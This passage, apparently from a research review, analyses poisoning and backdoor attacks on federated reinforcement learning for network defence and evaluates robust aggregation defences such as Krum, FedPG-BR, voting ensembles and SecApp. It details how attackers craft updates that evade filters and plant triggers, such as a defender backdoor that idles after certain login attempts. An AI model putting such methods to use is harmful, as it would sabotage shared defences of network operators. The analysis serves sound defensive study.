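The opposite-goal policy is in effect an extreme case of reward poisoning, since the attacker reverses every reward and trains on the result. Its failure here seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues' success with much smaller changes. The most likely explanation is that their agents all faced the same task, while Anwar and Raychowdhury's did not. In the mazes, an attacker often never met the situations that other agents met, so it could not learn what would hurt them there. Networks are more like the mazes, since a hostile operator may not know what a rival's traffic looks like. This makes false rewards less effective, but AdAMInG does not require that knowledge. However, an AdAMInG update points in almost exactly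 the opposite direction to everyone else's, which a server that compares directions could notice.

### How a bad policy spoils honest data

Honest agents collect their next records by following the shared policy, so a poisoned policy also degrades the data they train on. Ma and colleagues include this feedback loop in their constraints, even though the attacker never directly alters an honest agent's records.

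Suppose an honest defender can practise rescuing an operational server only after tracing an intruder through three machines. If it takes the right tracing action at each machine 90 per cent of the time, it reaches the rescue stage in 73 per cent of episodes. If poisoning lowers its success rate at each machine to 60 per cent, it reaches that stage in only 22 per cent. The defender then gets 70 per cent less practice at the rescue stage, and its own updates for that stage become noisier or stop improving.

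The loop can also work against the attacker. A bad policy earns honest agents low rewards, so their updates counteract it, which brings AdAMInG to an equilibrium. However, agents can correct only mistakes they still encounter, and only by trying other actions. Both groups of researchers measure the shared policy's performance, which combines the two effects, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from spoiled data.

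An attacker can avoid most of this correction by confining the bad action to rare states. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studies state-aware, sparse manipulation. Rare states also make the attack hard to find by testing. If a state comes up once in 10,000 decisions, independently of what came before, a test of 100 episodes with 30 steps each (3,000 decisions) misses it about three times in four.

Testing a policy is harder than testing a supervised model. A server that combines image classifiers can check each one on a few thousand labelled pictures, but a policy has to be run because its actions matter for their later consequences. In Ma and colleagues' federation of two agents, the server ran every uploaded model for ten episodes and weighted it by its share of the total reward. This often recovered part of the lost performance but never matched clean training, and Half Cheetah remained vulnerable.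 The formula would also favour worse policies for the CAGE defender, whose rewards are never positive. If an honest policy scored −4 and a malicious one −40, the malicious policy would receive 91 per cent of the weight. The server would have to shift the scores before calculating the weights.

Anwar and Raychowdhury let members test one another's policies. The server sends each policy to a randomly chosen member, collects the rewards that members report, and communicates less often with those whose policies do badly. This raised the distance the drones flew under attack from 6 metres to 1,042. An attacker can lie about the policies it tests, and in these experiments it always reported a poor score, but it could spoil only some of the results. Another drawback in network defence is that members would have to run an untrusted policy on their own network or build a realistic simulation of it.

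### Can an outsider poison the policy?

Ma and colleagues argue that attackers are more likely in practice to falsify only data than to control the agent's actions as well, because falsifying data requires less access. In their example, someone buys a connected device that belongs to a federation and feeds false signals to its sensors. Fang and colleagues take the opposite view and set aside manipulated environments and rewards as often impractical.

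The dispute matters when an outsider poisons honest participants, but it matters little when the participant itself is compromised. Whatever false rewards a compromised participant trains on, the server receives one update from it, and a defence that can withstand any update from that participant can withstand this one.

Changing what an agent observes in a network requires no special access. A subscriber can change a slicing agent's observations by requesting a different service or moving to a spot with poor reception, and anyone who attacks a defended network produces part of the defender's observations. Rewards are harder to manipulate, but it can be possible. The CAGE simulator calculates the defender's reward from the true number of compromised machines. In a real network that number is unknown and must be estimated with a detector, as in the CyberForce design, and an intruder can try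 to fool the detector.

An outsider lacks precision. To use Ma and colleagues' formula, it would need the agent's training objective and exact rewards, and it would have to produce each small change through traffic alone. Their random attack is closer to what an outsider can manage, but it did very little against PPO. Rangi, Xu and Tran-Thanh (2022) give a theoretical reason for doubt in *Understanding The Limits Of Poisoning Attacks In Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. They show for a single agent that when rewards are bounded, an attacker who manipulates only rewards or only actions cannot guarantee success. Network rewards usually have natural bounds, such as the capacity of a link. The result rules out only guaranteed success, so an attack may well work against a particular agent.

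An outsider has less precise control over each update, but can make up for this by influencing many at once. If it sends the same misleading traffic to ten networks, all ten honest participants submit updates skewed in the same direction, and a server that looks for outliers finds none. Most defences assume that malicious members are a minority, but this attack needs none. Impracticality is therefore a poor reason to exclude such attacks from an analysis of network defence. Neither Fang's nor Ma's group tests how much damage they would do, since every attack in their experiments comes from members the attacker controls.

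### Backdoors

The attacks described so far, except those confined to rare states, make the policy visibly worse. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026), a study of supervised models, distinguishes such attacks, which target a model's availability, from attacks on its integrity, including backdoors.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an agent by inserting a trigger into some of its observations and rewarding a chosen action whenever the trigger appears. For example, a defending agent could learn to do nothing after a certain sequence of login attempts but otherwise protect the network well. Honest members are unlikely to encounter that sequence, so their training is unlikely to remove the response. Anyone who can send the triggering traffic can then activate the backdoor from outside, as in an attack on federated agents at base stations.

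A policy with a complete backdoor may look different enough from the rest to arouse suspicion. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits the backdoor among several attackers. In its example, an attacker wants other agents to avoid the shortest path through a maze. One attacker could train in a copy of the maze with that path blocked, but its policy would take an obvious detour. Instead, two attackers each train with half of the obstacle in place. Each half leaves a gap, so both policies look nearly normal, but an honest agent that learns from both avoids the path. This example has no trigger, so the agent always avoids the path.

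Their general method, Co-Trojan, works on the trigger. The attackers examine which combinations of features vary most when a good agent acts normally. They hide the trigger in the combinations that hardly vary, where a change does not disturb normal behaviour. They then split these into separate groups, one per attacker, and each attacker trains a policy that reacts to its own part. Agents combine policies by averaging the probabilities that each policy gives to every action:

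$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

FedAvg averages parameters instead, so Co-Trojan's analysis does not carry over directly to the federations described so far.

Gao and colleagues' theoretical guarantee also gives little assurance that the attack can produce the sharp changes of behaviour an attacker would want. They prove that the combined policy lies within 2*LB* of the policy the attackers want, where *L* limits how sharply the policy can react to a change in its input and *B* limits the average size of the observations that contain a trigger. Two sets of action probabilities can never differ by more than 2 on this scale, so the bound is informative only if *LB* is below 1. In that case, the policy cannot switch completely from one action to another when it sees a trigger of about size *B*.

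The experiments are more persuasive. In the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest, agents with the assembled backdoor scored much lower when the trigger was present than when it was absent. The drop was similar to the one caused by TrojDRL, an established backdoor attack on single agents, and it appeared whether the attackers wanted to make the agent take a specific action or just play badly. The scores show that the split backdoor works, but they do not measure how often a detector would catch it. The claim that it is stealthier rests on the argument that each fragment changes a policy less.

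### What splitting a backdoor contributes

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, question the benefits of splitting a backdoor trigger among attackers. They reviewed 19 studies of coordinated backdoors in federated learning, a literature that describes split triggers as stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect. None of the 19 studies compared a split trigger with a whole one using the same attackers. The usual comparison is between several attackers who each have one piece of the trigger and a single attacker who has all of it, which changes both the number of attackers and whether the trigger is split.

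Lian and colleagues made that comparison in 875 training runs with image classifiers, using four small bars in the picture as the trigger. In the main experiments, the server sampled ten of 100 clients per round. Most of the advantage of several attackers over one came from the number of poisoned updates. Going from one attacker with the whole trigger to four or more raised the backdoor's success rate in every configuration, by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers had a smaller and less consistent effect, ranging from a loss of 16.5 points to a gain of 18.5 when both versions were given equal tuning. In one setting, a single attacker that injected the whole trigger four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers that injected it once each.

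The benefit of splitting the trigger depended on where the pieces were placed. When the bars were close together, as in the original attack, splitting brought no gain on colour images. Placing them in the four corners made the split trigger beat the whole one in every run on several datasets, and its lead grew after the attackers had left. It also survived one repair method better, with the backdoor still working in 58 per cent of cases afterwards, compared with 35 per cent for the whole trigger. But ordinary filters on the server caught updates from split-trigger attacks about as well as those from whole-trigger attacks.

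Splitting the trigger also produced several backdoors that could each work more or less alone, contrary to what the attackers supposedly taught the classifiers. In models trained on pieces of the trigger, the best single piece typically worked 86 per cent as well as the full trigger, compared with 19 per cent in models trained on the whole trigger.

Gao and colleagues' study is not among the 19, but its comparison has a similar gap. It compares cooperating attackers with TrojDRL, but not with the same attackers each using the whole trigger. If policies behave like image classifiers, a fragment assumed to be nearly harmless in Co-Trojan could work as a trigger by itself, and a server that tests only for the full trigger would be checking for the wrong thing. This is a conjecture, because Lian and colleagues tested only visible patches in images. A trigger made of packet timings or login attempts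 has no corners, so it is unclear which of its pieces would count as far apart.

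## Which aggregation rules resist malicious updates, and where do they fail?

Robust aggregation rules limit the effect of extreme updates. Suppose four honest participants each send an update of +1 and a malicious one sends −9. The average is −1, so averaging would move the shared policy in the wrong direction. The median is +1, and it would still be +1 if the attacker had sent −9,000.

In practice, honest updates differ because each participant trains on its own random experience. The table below compares five rules on honest updates of 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.6, which average 1, and the same malicious update of −9.

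| Rule | How the server combines the updates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Adds them up and divides by their number | −1 |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, drops the *c* largest and *c* smallest values and averages the rest (here *c* = 1) | 0.8 |
| Geometric median | Finds the point with the smallest total distance to all updates | 0.9 |
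| Krum | Adopts the one update that lies closest to its neighbours | 0.9 |

The original Krum needs an upper limit *f* on the number of malicious participants. With *N* participants, the server scores each update by summing its squared distances to the *N* − *f* − 2 nearest other updates. It then adopts the update with the lowest score. In the example, each update is compared with its two nearest neighbours. The update of 0.9 scores 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17, the update of 1.0 scores 0.26, and the update of −9 scores 188.

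The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, while Krum and the geometric median treat each update as a single point. The difference matters when honest participants have learned different things. If three of them send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of each parameter is 0, so the policy does not change. The geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the average.

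### How far an attacker can still move the result

All four robust results in the table fall short of 1, so the attacker has some influence even under these rules. Ganesh, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries*, measure this influence with a definition by Farhadkhani and colleagues. It calls a rule *F* resilient to *f* malicious participants if, whatever they send,

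$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_N)-\bar x\rVert\;\le\;\lambda\,\max_{i,j}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

Here *x̄* is the average of the honest updates, and the maximum on the right runs over pairs of honest participants. The possible error is proportional to how much honest participants disagree. The value of λ depends on the rule. No rule can work if half or more of the participants are malicious.

With three attackers among ten participants and a large neural network, the formulas that Ganesh and colleagues list give a λ of about 2.1 for the geometric median, 2.3 for both the trimmed mean and Krum, and 3.8 for the median. These bounds allow the combined update to be further from the honest average than any two honest updates are from each other. With three attackers among 100 participants, λ falls to 0.6 for the trimmed mean but stays at 2.0 for Krum, because Krum selects one participant's update and adding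 participants doesn't average out its noise.

Minimum diameter averaging has the lowest λ, 0.86 for three attackers among ten participants. The server averages the group of *N* − *f* updates that lie closest together. To find that group, it may have to check every possible one, which means 120 groups in this case but more than 10²⁵ for 30 attackers among 100. The search is feasible for a federation of ten telecommunications operators but not for one of hundreds of sensors.

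### FedPG-BR, a filter for policy gradients

These rules come from supervised learning. Fan and colleagues designed FedPG-BR for reinforcement learning, whose gradients are much noisier. Their filter requires σ, the largest possible distance between any single episode's gradient and the true gradient.

1. Each honest participant plays *B* episodes with the shared policy and returns the average gradient.
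2. The server finds the gradients that have more than half of all gradients within a distance *D*. It averages them and picks the gradient nearest to that average as the centre.
3. It keeps every gradient within *D* of the centre and discards the others.
4. If fewer gradients remain than there should be honest participants, it repeats steps 2 and 3 with the distance 2σ.
5. It averages the gradients it has kept and takes several steps with the result. Before each step it plays a few episodes itself, to correct the average for the changes in the policy since the participants computed their gradients.

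The distance in the first filter is

$$D=2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{V}{B}},\qquad V=2\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

where δ is the accepted probability that some honest gradients lie further apart than *D*. Averaging over more episodes brings honest gradients closer together, so the filter can be stricter when *B* is large. The fallback distance of 2σ never excludes an honest gradient, because none can lie more than σ from the truth. A malicious gradient that passes lies at most 3σ from the truth.

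After *T* rounds with a malicious share α below one half, the expected squared length of the gradient is at most

$$\frac{C}{T\,B^{1/3}}+\frac{8\sigma^2}{(1-\alpha)^2NB}+\frac{96\,\alpha^2\sigma^2V}{(1-\alpha)^2B}$$

The first term fades as training continues, and the second shrinks as more participants join. The third comes from the attackers. More episodes per round reduce it, but more rounds do not, nor do more participants if the malicious share stays the same. A small gradient means only that small changes would barely improve the policy, which can also be true of a poor policy.

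Fan and colleagues tested FedPG-BR with three attackers among ten agents on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Half Cheetah. The attackers sent noise, acted at random, or multiplied their honest gradient by −2.5. On Half Cheetah, two algorithms that used plain averaging did worse under attack than a single agent training alone. FedPG-BR did about as well as a federation of ten honest agents.

They also tried attackers who knew the filter, estimated σ from their own gradients and added 3σ to the average of those gradients. The attack slowed learning only slightly, but the test may have been weak. If the code adds 3σ to every parameter, as the printed formula suggests, the update of a network with hundreds of parameters is far outside the permitted distance and the filter removes it.

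The method requires an honest server that can run its own episodes in a copy of the environment. This is trivial for the cart-pole task, but rival operators would need a central party with a realistic model of their networks. Ganesh and colleagues object that collecting experience at the server could leak data. The proof also assumes that every participant faces the same environment.

### Later guarantees, with and without a server

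In the method of Ganesh and colleagues, Res-NHARPG, each agent keeps a running average of its gradients over all rounds and adjusts it whenever the policy changes. The server combines these averages with any resilient rule and moves the policy a fixed distance in the resulting direction, so an attacker gains nothing by making the combined update longer. Up to constants, the gap between the final policy and the best possible one is at most

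$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{1-\gamma}+\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{NT}}+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\log N+\log T}{T}}$$

where ε measures how well the policy network can represent good behaviour. This is a stronger kind of result than that for FedPG-BR, because it concerns the reward itself. The attackers' term, the one with λ, also fades with training. All honest agents estimate the same gradient, so their running averages draw together, and a resilient rule allows an error only in proportion to their disagreement. If sites have different environments, their averages settle on different gradients, and this argument no longer makes the attackers' influence disappear. Ganesh and colleagues leave such federations to future work.

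With minimum diameter averaging, the experience each agent needs is proportional to (1 + *f*²/*N*)/*N*, ignoring constants and logarithms, so 100 agents that include 10 attackers learn as fast as 50 honest ones, and 100 that include 30 attackers learn as fast as 10. Ganesh and colleagues classify the trimmed mean as equally good, but they treat the number of parameters as fixed while the federation grows. For a policy with 126,000 parameters, like the slicing operators' policy described earlier, their comparison applies only above about 31,000 honest participants. In smaller federations with a constant share of attackers, λ for the trimmed mean rises as participants join.

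The proof also requires every small change in the parameters to alter the action probabilities by some minimum amount. Many neural networks violate this. For example, in a network with max(0, ·) units, doubling a unit's input weight and halving its output weight leaves every output the same.

With three attackers among ten agents, all six rules tested achieved the maximum reward of 500 on Cart Pole. On Inverted Pendulum, only some of them reached the maximum in every case, and minimum diameter averaging was the one that did so consistently. Attackers that acted at random were harder to filter out than those that sent noise, because they computed real gradients from misleading experience.

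*Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues, 2024) removes the server. In its algorithm, DecByzPG, every agent sends its gradient to all the others, combines the gradients it receives with a robust rule, and updates its own policy. An attacker can send different gradients to different agents, which would make the honest agents' policies diverge, so the agents also exchange parameters in several rounds after each update. Each round at least halves the greatest distance between any two policies in a large group of honest agents.

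Without a server, this protection holds only if fewer than a quarter of the agents are malicious, compared with fewer than half when there is an honest server. It also needs more messages. Thirteen agents send 156 full-length messages in each exchange, whereas a server would receive 13 and send 13. Every member also sees every other member's gradient, so members of a federation of competitors could try to learn about each other's private data.

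With three attackers among 13 agents, DecByzPG learned Cart Pole and Lunar Lander almost as fast as an unattacked federation with plain averaging, and faster than one agent alone. The theoretical guarantee is weaker. If the malicious share stays constant, the bound on the experience each agent needs is of the same order as for a single agent using an ordinary policy gradient. Jordan and colleagues let the set of malicious agents change from round to round but assume that a malicious agent cannot alter its stored policy. This assumption is optimistic for a defended network, since an intruder who controls a machine for an hour can leave a changed policy behind.

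### An attack on direction

Noise and reversed gradients are easy to recognise as outliers. The Normalized attack by Fang and colleagues searches for updates that the server's rule will accept and that turn the combined update as far as possible from its honest direction. If *A* is the combined update without the attack and *Â* the one with it, the attackers maximise

$$\left\lVert\frac{A}{\lVert A\rVert}-\frac{\hat A}{\lVert\hat A\rVert}\right\rVert$$

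Dividing each update by its length leaves only its direction. The distance between two updates scaled this way is 0 if their directions agree, about 1.4 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. An attack that only maximises the distance before this scaling may make the update longer without changing its direction.

A filter that accepts or rejects updates has no useful derivative, so the attackers search in two stages instead of using calculus. In the first stage, they start from the honest direction and subtract λ times the signs of the average honest update (this λ is unrelated to the resilience measure above). Suppose the honest direction is (0.6, 0.8). Both signs are positive, so with λ = 0.7 the malicious update becomes (−0.1, 0.1), nearly at right angles to the honest one. The attackers run the server's rule on their own computer, raising λ as long as the combined direction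 turns further and lowering it otherwise. In the second stage, they search for the update's best length in the same way.

A simple calculation suggests why a distance filter allows this. Suppose the honest gradient is a single positive number *g* and the filter accepts anything within *D* of it. If a share α of the participants sends *g* − *D*, the average becomes *g* − α*D*, which has the wrong sign whenever *g* is smaller than α*D*. The noise in the gradients determines *D*, while *g* shrinks as the policy approaches an optimum. In the Cart Pole settings that Fang and colleagues used, the stricter of the two filters has a *D* of about 0.09, so nine attackers among 30 participants could reverse any gradient below about 0.03. FedPG-BR then reuses the distorted average in each of the server's own steps, about four per round with these settings.

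With 30 agents, nine of them malicious, the Normalized attack cut the reward of FedPG-BR on Cart Pole from 500 to 101.4. Attackers who saw only their own updates, and used them to estimate the honest agents' updates, still reduced it to 242.6. On Lunar Lander, the median reward fell from 219.3 to −33.3. None of the four older attacks tested substantially damaged FedPG-BR on any of the three tasks. The Normalized attack also worked when it began halfway through training.

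These rewards are averages over only ten episodes, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 500 to 101.4. The result doesn't contradict the FedPG-BR theorem, because the theorem doesn't cover these settings. For 30 agents that each play 16 episodes per round, the theorem requires δ below about 0.0004, but the experiments used 0.6. It also requires at least 25 episodes per round. The settings may be sensible in practice, but an operator who copies them cannot rely on the proof.

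### Separate groups that vote

Fang and colleagues propose a defence that trains *K* policies instead of a single shared one. The server hashes each agent's identity to assign it to one of *K* groups, which makes the assignment arbitrary but repeatable. Each group trains its own policy with a robust aggregation rule such as the median or FedPG-BR. When an agent acts, it runs all *K* policies and takes the action that most of them output.

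A theorem certifies the vote. Let *v*(*x*) be the number of policies that choose the winning action *x* when everyone is honest, and *v*(*y*) the number that choose the runner-up *y*. The winner stays the same if the number of malicious agents is at most

$$n'=\left\lfloor\frac{v(x)-v(y)-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where *t* is 1 if *y* would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The proof makes the worst possible assumption, that a single malicious agent controls the policy of its whole group. Each attacker can then move one vote from *x* to *y*, which narrows the lead by two. With five groups, a unanimous vote is safe against two malicious agents, a vote of four to one against one, and a vote of three to two against none.

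The experiments split about 30 agents into five groups. Nine of the agents were attackers, far more than the certificate covers. If the hash assigns agents at random to groups of six, a given group has no attackers only about 9 per cent of the time, and the chance that three of the five groups, a majority, have none is about 1 in 6,500. Yet under the Normalized attack on Cart Pole, the vote raised FedPG-BR's score from 101.4 to the full 500. The robustness Fang and colleagues measured therefore depends on the rule inside each group. Their results support this, since groups that used plain averaging remained vulnerable.

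It is less clear why a rule that fails among 30 agents should hold in a group of six. The undivided federation failed when 30 per cent of its agents were attackers, but in about four out of five random divisions, at least three groups contain two or more attackers, which is at least a third of each group. The ensemble also did well with 12 attackers, although in about a third of random divisions with that many, attackers make up at least half of each of three or more groups, where no rule can guarantee anything. The particular division may have been lucky, the attack may work less well on small groups, or voting may cancel mistakes that differ from one group to the next. The published tests do not separate these explanations.

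More groups would extend the certificate to more attackers, but would leave fewer agents in each group. Even with a unanimous vote, the server needs 19 groups to cover nine attackers, with an average of 1.6 agents in each. In larger federations too, if 30 per cent of agents are malicious, the number of groups must exceed 60 per cent of the number of agents, so the average group has fewer than 1.7 members. Agents in groups this small learn almost independently and lose most of the faster learning they joined the federation for. Even with five groups, each policy learns from a fifth of the experience, though on Cart Pole and Inverted Pendulum the groups could still reach the maximum reward.

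The certificate also applies to only one state at a time. To protect a whole episode, it must hold in every state the agent visits, because a single changed action can lead the agent to different states. If the certificate held in 99 per cent of states, independently of one another, a 30-step episode of network defence would visit only certified states 74 per cent of the time, and a 500-step Cart Pole episode less than 1 per cent of the time. Even where it holds, the certificate guarantees only that the attack does not change the action, and the unattacked policies may have agreed on a bad one.

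For continuous actions such as shares of bandwidth, the agent takes the geometric median of the *K* proposed actions. The attack can then move the result by at most

$$\frac{2w\,(K-n')}{K-2n'}$$

where *n′* is the number of malicious agents and *w* the largest distance, before the attack, between any group's action and the combined one. With five groups, the limit is 2.7*w* for one malicious agent and 6*w* for two. If the groups' bandwidth allocations lie within 0.05 of the combined one, two attackers could shift it by up to 0.3, the largest share that one user could receive in the slicing system described earlier. With three attackers the formula gives no bound.

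### Honest participants that look malicious

All these defences treat distance from the majority as a sign of malice, but in network defence the most distant update may contain the most useful new information. Suppose ten sites send updates with two parameters, one for a common attack and one for a new attack that has struck only the tenth site. Nine sites send (1, 0) and the tenth sends (1, 5). Plain averaging gives (1, 0.5), so some of what the tenth site learned reaches the others. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum all return (1, 0), which discards it. A saboteur who wanted the others to ignore the new attack could send (1, −5), which is exactly as far from the majority as the honest update, so distance alone cannot distinguish the two.

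Under a trimmed mean that drops three values at each end, the lesson starts to spread only when a fourth site has learned it, and under the median only when a fifth has. The other sites therefore get protection against a new attack only after the attack has hit a large part of the federation, although early warning was a main reason to join. If the tenth site replaces its policy with the shared one every round, it also loses the response it has just learned.

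FedPG-BR would admit the tenth site's update if 2σ were at least 5, but it could then also admit malicious updates up to 7.5 from the true gradient, when the common signal has a length of only 1. Voting has the same weakness, since a group that has learned the new response is outvoted by four that have not. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that honest agents that behave like malicious ones count towards the number of malicious agents their certificate tolerates.

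One experiment tested agents in different environments, but only by adding small random noise to the rewards. FedPG-BR scored below 100 under the Normalized attack, while the voting ensemble withstood it. The added noise doesn't make sites need different policies, so the experiment doesn't show how often a filter would reject useful updates.

Reines (2026), in a master's thesis on supervised intrusion detectors that organisations train together, also identifies the problem of telling malicious updates from legitimate differences between organisations. The thesis combines Krum and the median with FedProx, a form of the regularisation described earlier, which makes honest updates more alike and so easier to separate from malicious ones.

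### Checks in a simulator

A server could judge a policy by what it does instead of by its distance from the others. Earlier experiments did this by running each uploaded policy for a few episodes or having members test one another's policies. A realistic simulator would allow many more tests without putting a live network at risk.

In *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built such a simulator for cars that must brake without hitting their neighbours. It is a digital twin, a virtual copy of a real system, based on drone recordings of a motorway in Baltimore. The agents train in varied scenarios from the twin, and the researchers evaluate the final policy in more than 50,000 of them. However, their defence, SecApp, filters gradients by distance, much like FedPG-BR, and does not run each participant's policy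 in the twin to decide whether to accept it.

The server first finds a central gradient that most others lie close to. It then accepts every gradient whose distance from the previous round's combined gradient is at most λ times the central gradient's distance from it. Here λ is a chosen factor, and 10 worked in all the reported tests. In the main tests, two of ten agents were malicious. The percentages are the scenarios without a collision:

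| Attack | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | FedPG-BR | SecApp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trim | 15 | 7 | 7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| FTI | 12 | 14 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 100 |
| MinMax | 13 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 14 | 100 |
| MinSum | 10 | 14 | 100 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

Every older rule in the table fails against at least two of the attacks, and FedPG-BR fails against three. An agent that trained alone with the same noise-reduction technique avoided collisions in 89 per cent of scenarios, so an honest participant in one of the failed federations would have done far better training alone. The results support the finding that FedPG-BR can fail, but the two studies are not fully independent because Minghong Fang is an author of both.

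SecApp's perfect scores deserve some caution because its last filter can be very loose. Suppose the previous combined gradient was 1 and the central gradient is now 1.5. With λ = 10, the server accepts anything within 5 of the old value, from −4 to 6, including gradients that the first step identified as far from the majority. If three of ten agents sent −3.9 and the others sent 1.5, the average would be slightly negative. The convergence theorem rules this out by requiring a smaller λ whenever the central gradient has moved far since the last round, but a fixed λ of 10 does not always meet that condition.

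Setting λ too low also reduced safety. At 0.1, the share of collision-free scenarios fell to between 11 and 23 per cent under attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the rejection of honest gradients, but that alone does not fully explain the fall, because every scenario was collision-free at the same setting when nobody attacked. With their preferred settings, SecApp wrongly excluded at most 3.8 per cent of honest agents. Those agents all learned the same driving task, however, so the figure is weak evidence of how SecApp would treat a site that faces a new attack.

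Testing every submitted policy would take a lot of computing. For a 95 per cent chance of encountering a once-in-10,000 state like the one described earlier, the server needs about 1,000 episodes of 30 steps for each participant in each round. If participants send gradients, the server must first apply each one to the shared policy, and a single small step may change the reward by less than the test's random variation. One thorough test before deployment takes less computing. It can keep a visibly ruined policy off the network, but it cannot identify which participant ruined it. Zhang and colleagues cite 99.95 per cent without a collision as the standard for real use, which a policy could meet even with a backdoor that causes a crash in fewer than one in 2,000 test scenarios.

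Testing updates in a simulator helps an honest site with an unusual update only if the simulator includes the new attack that the site has seen. Otherwise the site's updated policy looks no better than the old one, and may look worse if it has become more cautious. For the server to reproduce the attack, the site would have to describe it in detail, disclosing some of the information that federation was supposed to keep private.

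### Aggregation in layers

Another approach is to combine updates within small groups, then combine the groups' results. *Byzantine-resilient UAV swarm federated reinforcement learning for low-altitude economy* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hierarchical rule of this kind for drones that learn to coordinate while in flight. It reports strong resilience to severe attacks in a simulation where the drones round up a target. Grouping suits large federations because no server has to compare every pair of updates. If each group contains similar sites, honest updates within it are also closer together, so a filter can be stricter without rejecting them.

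Aggregating in layers can also make it easier for a minority to control the result. A single median over nine participants withstands four attackers. If the server forms three groups of three, takes the median of each and then takes the median of those three results, four attackers can control the outcome when two of them are in each of two groups. With many large groups, slightly more than a quarter of all participants is enough. Random assignment makes such a concentration less likely, but grouping by similarity makes it easier because an attacker can choose its group by imitating the traffic of the sites in it.

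## What happened when federated agents on network tasks were attacked?

Most of the direct evidence comes from three studies. One used malware on physical radio sensors. The other two, both by a group at the University of Ottawa and Ericsson, simulated base stations that learn when to switch themselves off. Each study measured how much an attack reduced the federation's performance, but none compared the attacked federation with participants that trained alone.

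### Malware on radio sensors

The CyberForce agents choose countermeasures based on 85 features of a device's behaviour, such as system calls and network activity. Two minutes after each choice, the anomaly detector gives a reward of +1 if the behaviour looks normal and −1 if it does not. The agents train for 100 episodes between exchanges.

Feng and colleagues first exposed every device to all six malware samples. With ten devices, the shared policy chose the right countermeasure in 96 per cent of test cases after 400 episodes per device. With 20 devices, it took 200 episodes per device, while a single learner that held all the data needed 1,300. At two minutes or more per trial on a live device, training for 400 episodes instead of 1,300 saves at least 30 hours. But the ten devices used 4,000 episodes between them, about three times as many as the single learner. Both approaches ended above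 98 per cent.

The researchers then removed one malware sample from the training of some devices and tested the shared policy on that sample. When four of the ten devices had not trained on it, the policy produced by plain averaging still countered it in at least 92 per cent of cases, whichever sample was removed. Krum, which adopts a single participant's model, scored 14 per cent or less on four of the six samples, although six devices had learned the right response. The trimmed mean did well on four samples and badly on two. Robust rules can therefore discard useful responses on a real network task, even when most participants have learned them.

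Averaging succeeded partly because related malware calls for the same countermeasure, not only because devices shared what they had learned. When none of the ten devices had seen a sample, the averaged policy still countered five of the six at least 94 per cent of the time, but it countered the ransomware only 33 per cent of the time. In a federation of 20, the same test gave 0 per cent for four samples. One of these was Dataleak, which the averaged policy countered 96 per cent of the time once six of the 20 devices had seen it, so in that case knowledge clearly spread between devices. These scores come without any measure of variation between training runs, and they change so much with the size of the federation that a single figure means little. When each device lacked three samples at random, all three rules scored between 60 and 85 per cent.

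For the poisoning tests, Feng and colleagues corrupted between 10 and 90 per cent of the devices in three ways:

| Attack | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the labels for normal and infected behaviour | Declines once more than half are poisoned | Same | Falls to 60 per cent with more than three poisoned |
| Add noise to the training data | Holds while fewer than half are poisoned | Same | Same, then falls below 50 per cent at 70 per cent poisoned |
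| Add noise to the network's parameters | Falls to about 50 per cent with one poisoned | Withstands one, but no better than averaging above three | Stays above 95 per cent with 70 per cent poisoned |

Krum's success with seven of ten devices poisoned does not contradict the theorem that no rule can work once half the participants are malicious, because the theorem concerns the worst attack and these attackers added random noise. Their models probably lay far from one another as well as from the honest ones, which left the three honest models as the closest group. If all seven had sent the same bad model, Krum would have selected it.

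With plain averaging, one noisy device in ten halved the accuracy. A device that encounters all six samples would probably do far better learning alone, since the single learner exceeded 98 per cent. But that learner had data from ten devices, so its result is only a rough substitute for a comparison with independent learning, which is missing.

The anomaly detector also missed most failures. For four of the six samples, it classified the device as normal more than 99 per cent of the time after the agent had applied the wrong countermeasure. An agent rewarded by this detector would earn +1 whatever it did, so it could not learn which countermeasure works. Feng and colleagues nevertheless describe the feedback as precise. Their 98 per cent accuracy is hard to explain unless the training rewards came from the known labels. On live sensors, every honest device would receive the same false rewards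 from the detector, so robust aggregation would not help.

### Base stations that learn when to sleep

*Distributed Attacks over Federated Reinforcement Learning-enabled Cell Sleep Control* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) simulates one large base station that is always on and eight small ones that can be active, asleep or in deep sleep. Deep sleep cuts a station's power to 35 per cent, but the station takes longer to wake. While a small station sleeps, the large one carries its traffic. Each small station trains a deep Q-network whose reward rises with throughput and falls with dropped packets and power use. The large station also acts as the server and averages the eight models with equal weights. The researchers measure energy efficiency as total throughput divided by total power.

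In the first attack, one station falsified the rewards in 5 per cent of its training records, or 0.625 per cent of all records in the federation. Energy efficiency fell by 18 per cent at an average load of 70 Mbps per station, the heaviest tested. According to the paper's text, the attacker raised the reward for staying active and lowered it for sleeping, but the printed formula does the opposite.

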